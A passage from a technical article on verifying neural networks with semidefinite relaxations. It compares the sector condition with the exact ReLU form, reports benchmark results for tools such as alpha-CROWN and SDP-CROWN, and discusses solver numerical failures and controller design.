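A classifier certificate therefore needs both sign constraints and an upper limit, but the sector condition supplies only the upper limit. Used alone, without bounds on the neurons' inputs, it is nearly useless for classification at any depth because it always allows the zero output. The measurements are consistent with this but cannot confirm it until the constraint sets are clear.

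Maleki and Adibi also tried a variant that keeps only y(y − x) = 0 for each neuron. It allows the outputs 0 and x but nothing between them, unlike the sector condition. For one hidden layer and a linear property, however, the SDP gives the same bound with either, by the earlier argument about raising P[y²]. On one image of an 8, at ε = 0.1, dropping the sign constraints raised the nine bounds by 0.17 to 0.40. The bound for the digit 2 rose from −0.18 to 0.04, so the image lost its certificate. The same caution applies to these figures. The variant allows every neuron to output 0, so its bound of −0.52 for the digit 5 is possible only if the output bias for 8 is at least 0.52 larger than the one for 5.

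### Bounding the outputs of a collision-avoidance network

Khalife and colleagues tested the exact form on ACAS Xu, a family of networks used to advise aircraft on avoiding collisions. Each network has six hidden layers and five outputs. The task is to find an interval for each output that is guaranteed to contain it for every input in a given box, and narrower intervals are better.

They ran three versions of their SDP. The simplest uses the exact form for each neuron. The next adds products between neurons, in blocks of up to ten. The last also tightens the bounds on each neuron's input, layer by layer. They also ran three existing tools for comparison. NNV and CORA compute sets of reachable values through the network, and α-CROWN passes linear bounds through it. The table gives the average width for the first output and the time to compute all ten bounds for one network.

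| Method | Width | Time per network |
|---|---|---|
| Exact form, products and tightened bounds | 93.1 | 43 min, plus the tightening |
| Exact form and products | 128.2 | 40 min |
| Exact form | 182.2 | 83 s |
| NNV | 332.0 | 5.9 s |
| α-CROWN | 373.3 | 3.1 s |
| CORA | 5,241.5 | 0.16 s |

The exact form alone halves the width that α-CROWN gives. Adding the products reduces the width by another 30 per cent but makes the SDP about 29 times slower. With the products, each block of ten neurons needs a 20 × 20 matrix of multipliers with 210 different entries, while the exact form alone needs 30 separate multipliers.

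Tighter input bounds help about as much as the products do. In the sixth hidden layer, these bounds were on average 62 per cent narrower than those from interval arithmetic, and 96 to 98 per cent narrower with a richer set of directions. They also help outside the SDP. When Khalife and colleagues passed them to α-CROWN, its output intervals shrank by about a third.

The same SDPs proved three standard safety properties for every network they apply to. When a single SDP could not prove a property for the whole input box, Khalife and colleagues split the box and tried again on the pieces.

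No run used the sector condition alone on these ReLU networks. For tanh, the sector condition and the bound −1 ≤ y ≤ 1 gave wider intervals than the set of nine constraints. But with two multipliers per neuron instead of nine, the solver needed 40 to 95 per cent less time. On the largest networks it took 18 seconds instead of 378.

### The price of the matrix

Most of the computation comes from the SDP itself, whichever description it uses. The matrix has a row for every network input and every neuron, plus one for the constant 1. Using the sector condition instead of the exact form removes two multipliers per neuron and at most the row for the constant. A network with 10,000 neurons gives a matrix with at least 50 million distinct entries, and the solver has to keep that matrix semidefinite. Chiu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Affine-Image Propagation for Tight and Scalable Neural Network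 Verification*, consider full SDPs too computationally demanding beyond about this size.

Maleki and Adibi save time by first computing a faster bound with linear programming, then running the SDP only on the images that this bound fails to certify. At ε = 0.1 this cut the average time from 329 to 191 minutes and still certified 88 per cent. Adding the SDP's constraints in stages reduced the average to 134 minutes.

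At ε = 0.25, the combination certified 36 per cent of the images, compared with 22 per cent for the SDP alone. Maleki and Adibi attribute such differences to the solver's failure to converge on some images. In deep networks, these failures become the main obstacle.

### When the SDP has no interior

The standard algorithms for SDPs are interior-point methods, which move through matrices whose eigenvalues are all positive. The problem is strictly feasible if such a matrix satisfies the constraints with every inequality strict. Without strict feasibility, optimal multipliers may not exist or may be unbounded, and rounding errors can ruin the result.

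For the identity ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) = x, for example, the cross-neuron products force the lifted square of a linear expression to be zero. Every allowed matrix then has a zero eigenvalue, and the multipliers must grow without limit as the bound approaches the true value.

In *Interior-Point Vanishing Problem in Semidefinite Relaxations for Neural Network Verification*, Ueda, Kobayashi and colleagues (2025) found that ordinary deep networks have the same problem. They trained networks with 20 ReLUs per layer and computed how large the smallest eigenvalue of an allowed matrix can be. On MNIST images shrunk to 5 × 5 pixels, the average was about 2 · 10⁻⁵ for two hidden layers, 2 · 10⁻⁶ for four, 8 · 10⁻⁸ for six and 4 · 10⁻⁹ for eight. With ten or more layers, it was zero to within numerical error, even though the solver used 512-bit numbers.

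The exact form does not by itself remove the interior. For one neuron with input x between −1 and 1 and output y, consider the matrices vvᵀ with v = (1, x, y). Their average over x = −1, 0 and 1 is positive definite because the three vectors, (1, −1, 0), (1, 0, 0) and (1, 1, 1), are linearly independent. This average also satisfies the sign constraints and the input limit strictly.

Ueda and colleagues point to neurons that are always inactive. If the upper limit on even one neuron's output is zero, then P[y²] must be zero for that neuron, and a matrix with a zero on its diagonal cannot have only positive eigenvalues. But their preprocessing already removes every neuron with a computed upper limit of zero, so this argument does not apply to the neurons that remain.

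A small change extends the argument to the remaining neurons. If an output is bounded between 0 and u, the SDP requires P[y²] ≤ u·P[y]. Since P[y] is at most the square root of P[y²], it follows that P[y²] ≤ u². The smallest eigenvalue can't exceed any diagonal entry, so if u = 10⁻⁴ for even one neuron, the smallest eigenvalue is at most 10⁻⁸.

Ueda and colleagues also prove an upper bound on the smallest eigenvalue in terms of the weights, which shows that a single neuron with very small weights and bias can make that eigenvalue very small. The bound is never below the smallest squared length of a neuron's weight vector, with the bias included, so it doesn't explain eigenvalues like 10⁻⁹ in networks with weights of ordinary size.

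### Five attempted remedies

Ueda and colleagues tried five changes to the SDP, this time on full-size MNIST images. The table gives the share of problems that a standard solver finished. A problem counts as finished if the bounds from the relaxation and from the multipliers agree to within 10⁻⁶.

| Version | 8 layers | 10 layers | 12 layers | 16 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raghunathan's SDP | 98% | 14% | 0% | 0% |
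| Batten's SDP | 82% | 2% | 0% | 0% |
| Equation holds only to within 0.01 | 100% | 100% | 78% | 24% |
| Leaky version | 82% | 4% | 0% | 0% |
| Matrix rescaled | 88% | 8% | 0% | 0% |
| Weights rescaled | 88% | 8% | 0% | 0% |
| No limits on hidden outputs | 100% | 100% | 100% | 66% |

The leaky version, which is the most relevant to the choice between the two descriptions, replaces the complementarity equation with the sector inequality, keeps y ≥ x and loosens y ≥ 0 to y ≥ 0.01x. It hardly helps, probably because the sector inequality still limits P[y²] from above, which is the side that squeezes the eigenvalues. The tolerance of 0.01 loosens both sides and works much better, but it noticeably weakens the bounds.

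The best remedy was to remove the limits on the outputs of the hidden layers, which the relaxation does not strictly need. Ueda and colleagues found that removing them reduced accuracy only slightly, and concluded that the limits do more harm than good. Their comparison covers only problems that every version solved, so it includes almost no networks with ten or more layers. Raghunathan and colleagues had found that such limits make the bounds for deep networks much stronger, and Chiu and colleagues call tight intermediate bounds critical.

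Removing the limits also removes the equation's advantage over the sector inequality for a linear property of a plain ReLU network. The two then give the same bound, as long as the SDP keeps the sign constraints.

The eigenvalues don't fully explain why this remedy works. In a separate test without the hidden limits, the standard solver finished every ten-layer problem, even though the smallest eigenvalue still fell by about a factor of ten or more for every two layers, to around 10⁻⁹ at ten layers.

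An unfinished problem may still yield a certificate, which only needs multipliers that satisfy the matrix inequality and give a bound on the right side of zero. The solver may find these long before the two bounds agree to six decimals, but Ueda and colleagues did not count such cases. Another possible approach is facial reduction, which rewrites the SDP with a smaller matrix so that its feasible set has an interior. They did not try it because the rewriting itself requires solving SDPs and may run into the same numerical trouble.

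### Keeping part of the SDP at larger scale

Bound propagation avoids the large matrix. To bound a weighted sum of the last layer's outputs, it replaces each ReLU with a linear bound, which gives a linear function of the previous layer's outputs. It repeats this layer by layer back to the network's input, where the minimum or maximum of a linear function is easy to find. The calculation resembles an ordinary training step and runs quickly on graphics processors.

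When α-CROWN needs a lower bound on a neuron, it uses y ≥ αx with α between 0 and 1. This is a weighted sum of the sign constraints, with weight α on y ≥ x and 1 − α on y ≥ 0. For an upper bound, it uses the top edge of the triangle from earlier. It then adjusts every neuron's α to get the tightest bound it can.

The weakness of α-CROWN is that it treats the possible inputs of a layer as a box. Suppose n neurons have inputs that together lie in a ball of radius r around zero. The box around this ball lets every input reach r at once, so the triangle gives

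Σyᵢ ≤ ½Σxᵢ + ½nr.

In the ball, Σ|xᵢ| is at most √n·r. The sector condition says that yᵢ differs from xᵢ/2 by at most |xᵢ|/2, so

Σyᵢ ≤ ½Σxᵢ + ½√n·r.

For 100 neurons and r = 1, the constant falls from 50 to 5. In this case, the sector condition alone is enough to prove the bound.

SDP-CROWN (Chiu et al., 2025) gets constants of this kind from the lifted relaxation. For each layer, it keeps a box and an ellipsoid, derives a formula for the constant from the SDP, and inserts the resulting linear bound into the usual backward pass. The formula has one extra number to adjust, and the method doesn't have to solve a large SDP.

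SDP-CROWN's ellipsoid must have axes along the coordinate directions, but multiplying by a weight matrix usually tilts it. Suppose the previous layer's outputs p and q lie in a disc of radius 1, and two neurons receive p + 0.1q and p − 0.1q. The possible input pairs form a thin tilted ellipse that reaches √2 from the centre along one diagonal and 0.1 · √2 along the other. SDP-CROWN encloses it in a circle of radius √2, which is ten times too wide in the thin direction. The error is small for networks trained so that input changes have little effect on their output, but can be large for others.

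The affine-image method of Chiu and colleagues keeps the tilted shape by representing the inputs as Wx + b for some x in the previous ellipsoid. A valid bound then requires a number σ that is at least as large as every eigenvalue of a matrix built from W and the multipliers. Imposing this exactly would mean solving a large SDP again. The method instead uses a sufficient condition that, in each row of the matrix, the diagonal entry plus a weighted sum of the absolute values of the other entries is at most σ. It adjusts these weights together with the multipliers. It also chooses the slope of each linear bound freely, whereas SDP-CROWN takes the slopes from α-CROWN.

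The table shows the share of images certified and the average time per image. The radius is the largest allowed change to the whole image, measured as the square root of the sum of squared pixel changes. CIFAR-10 is a set of small colour photographs. The first two networks were trained so that changes to the image have little effect on their output.

| Network and radius | α-CROWN | SDP-CROWN | Affine-image | Limit set by attacks |
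|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected, 1.0 | 1.5% (1.4 s) | 32.5% (1.9 s) | 44% (2.1 s) | 50.5% |
| CIFAR-10, large convolutional, 8/255 | 2.5% (11 s) | 63.5% (39 s) | 66.5% (7.7 s) | 72.5% |
| MNIST, small convolutional, 0.25 | 0% (2.5 s) | 33% (7.8 s) | 90.5% (4.4 s) | 98.5% |
| CIFAR-10, convolutional, 32/255 | 0.5% (2.5 s) | 9% (8.0 s) | 39.5% (25 s) | 63.5% |

Splitting unstable neurons into their active and inactive cases raised the last two results to 96.5 and 49 per cent, taking 7 and 49 seconds respectively. A version of α-CROWN with the same kind of splitting reached only 2.5 and 12.5 per cent, with a limit of 150 seconds per image.

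These numbers aren't directly comparable to the hours that Maleki and Adibi report, because the networks and the allowed changes differ. The advantage over α-CROWN also depends on the shape of the input set. A separate limit on each pixel gives a box, which α-CROWN represents exactly at the input, while a limit on the whole image gives a ball.

### One proof for several activation functions

The sector condition's looseness helps when one proof should cover several functions, as with Lur'e's actuators. Besides the ReLU and tanh, the sector [0, 1] contains every leaky ReLU whose negative slope is between 0 and 1, and the exponential linear unit with its usual parameter 1, which equals eˣ − 1 for negative x. A certificate that uses only the sector condition covers all of them, even if different neurons use different functions.

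The certificate for y₁ + y₂ ≤ 1 in the |x| network was of this kind, so the bound still holds if tanh replaces one or both ReLUs. The certificate for y₁ + y₂ ≥ 0 used y ≥ 0 for both neurons, so it no longer proves the bound when either neuron is tanh, which can be negative. The sum is still positive at x = ±0.5 when only one neuron is tanh. With a ReLU for y₁ and tanh for y₂, it is 0.5 − tanh(0.5) ≈ 0.04 at x = 0.5 and tanh(0.5) ≈ 0.46 at x = −0.5, and these values swap if the two activations are exchanged.

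### Designing a controller

So far, the network has been given and only the certificate has been unknown. When engineers design a controller together with its stability proof, both contain unknowns, and these are multiplied together. The sector condition lets engineers remove these products.

Take a discrete-time loop with one state s and one neuron. First write the neuron's output as y = (x + z)/2. Then y(y − x) = (z² − x²)/4, so the sector condition becomes z² ≤ x². In terms of z, the loop is

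s⁺ = as + bz, x = cs + dz,

where s⁺ is the next state. With V = ps² and a positive multiplier λ, stability follows if

p(as + bz)² − ps² + λ((cs + dz)² − z²) < 0

for all s and z that are not both zero. If a, b, c and d are known, this is linear in p and λ. If they are unknown, it contains products such as pa². But the condition holds exactly when the matrix

| | | | |
|---|---|---|---|
| p | 0 | pa | λc |
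| 0 | λ | pb | λd |
| pa | pb | p | 0 |
| λc | λd | 0 | λ |

has only positive eigenvalues. Now treat pa, pb, λc and λd as the unknowns. The matrix is linear in them and in p and λ, so the search is an SDP. Dividing by p and λ afterwards gives the controller.

In a real design, the machine's equations are fixed, so the designer needs a further change of variables. Junnarkar and colleagues make this change for controllers with many neurons. For a linear machine, they show that the resulting convex condition is equivalent to the original one.

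The exact form does not fit into this scheme, because the step to the larger matrix requires positive multipliers on the squares of the neurons' inputs. The complementarity equation becomes z² = x², and its multiplier may be negative. A cross-neuron product such as y₁y₂ ≥ 0 contains x₁x₂, which can have either sign. One can still use the exact form to check a finished controller, and may then be able to prove more than the sector condition allowed during the design.

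Recent work still relies on sectors for this reason. In *Imitation Learning with Safety and L^2 Stability Certificates for Boundary Control*, Biazetto, Fiacchini and colleagues (2025) train a tanh network to control an unstable reaction–diffusion process from one end. In this process, a quantity spreads along a line and also grows by itself. The network learns to imitate a slower expert controller, while convex conditions based on local sectors guarantee that the process settles at a chosen rate. The training also enlarges the set of starting states for which this guarantee holds.

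### Comparing two inputs

Some properties concern two runs of the same network, such as how much the output can change when the input changes by a given amount. Proofs of these properties use the differences Δx and Δy between the two runs, which do not satisfy the exact form in general.

Let a neuron's input move from 2 to −2. Its output moves from 2 to 0, so Δx = −4 and Δy = −2. The output changes by half as much as the input. The product is

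Δy(Δy − Δx) = −2 · (−2 + 4) = −4,

which satisfies the sector inequality but not the equation. The sign constraints fail too. Here Δy is negative, and if the input moves the other way, from −2 to 2, then Δy = 2 is smaller than Δx = 4.

The sector condition holds for all differences, as we saw when comparing pairs of neurons. Fazlyab and colleagues show the same for tanh and the sigmoid function 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), although the sigmoid itself isn't in the sector because it equals ½ at zero.

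For the ReLU, the sector condition describes the differences exactly. For any k between 0 and 1 and any positive D, moving the input from −(1 − k)D to kD changes the input by D and the output by kD. Moving it back gives the negative changes. Every point of the double wedge is therefore a possible pair (Δx, Δy), so no valid constraint on a single neuron's differences can exclude any of them.

In the |x| network, the earlier identity for x² − f² also holds when differences replace the values, so the sector condition implies that the output never changes more than the input. The reverse inequality, f² ≥ x², fails for differences because moving x from 1 to −1 leaves |x| unchanged.

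If a comparison needs the exact form, the certificate can include both runs in full, with all three constraints for each neuron in each run. The matrix then has almost twice as many rows.
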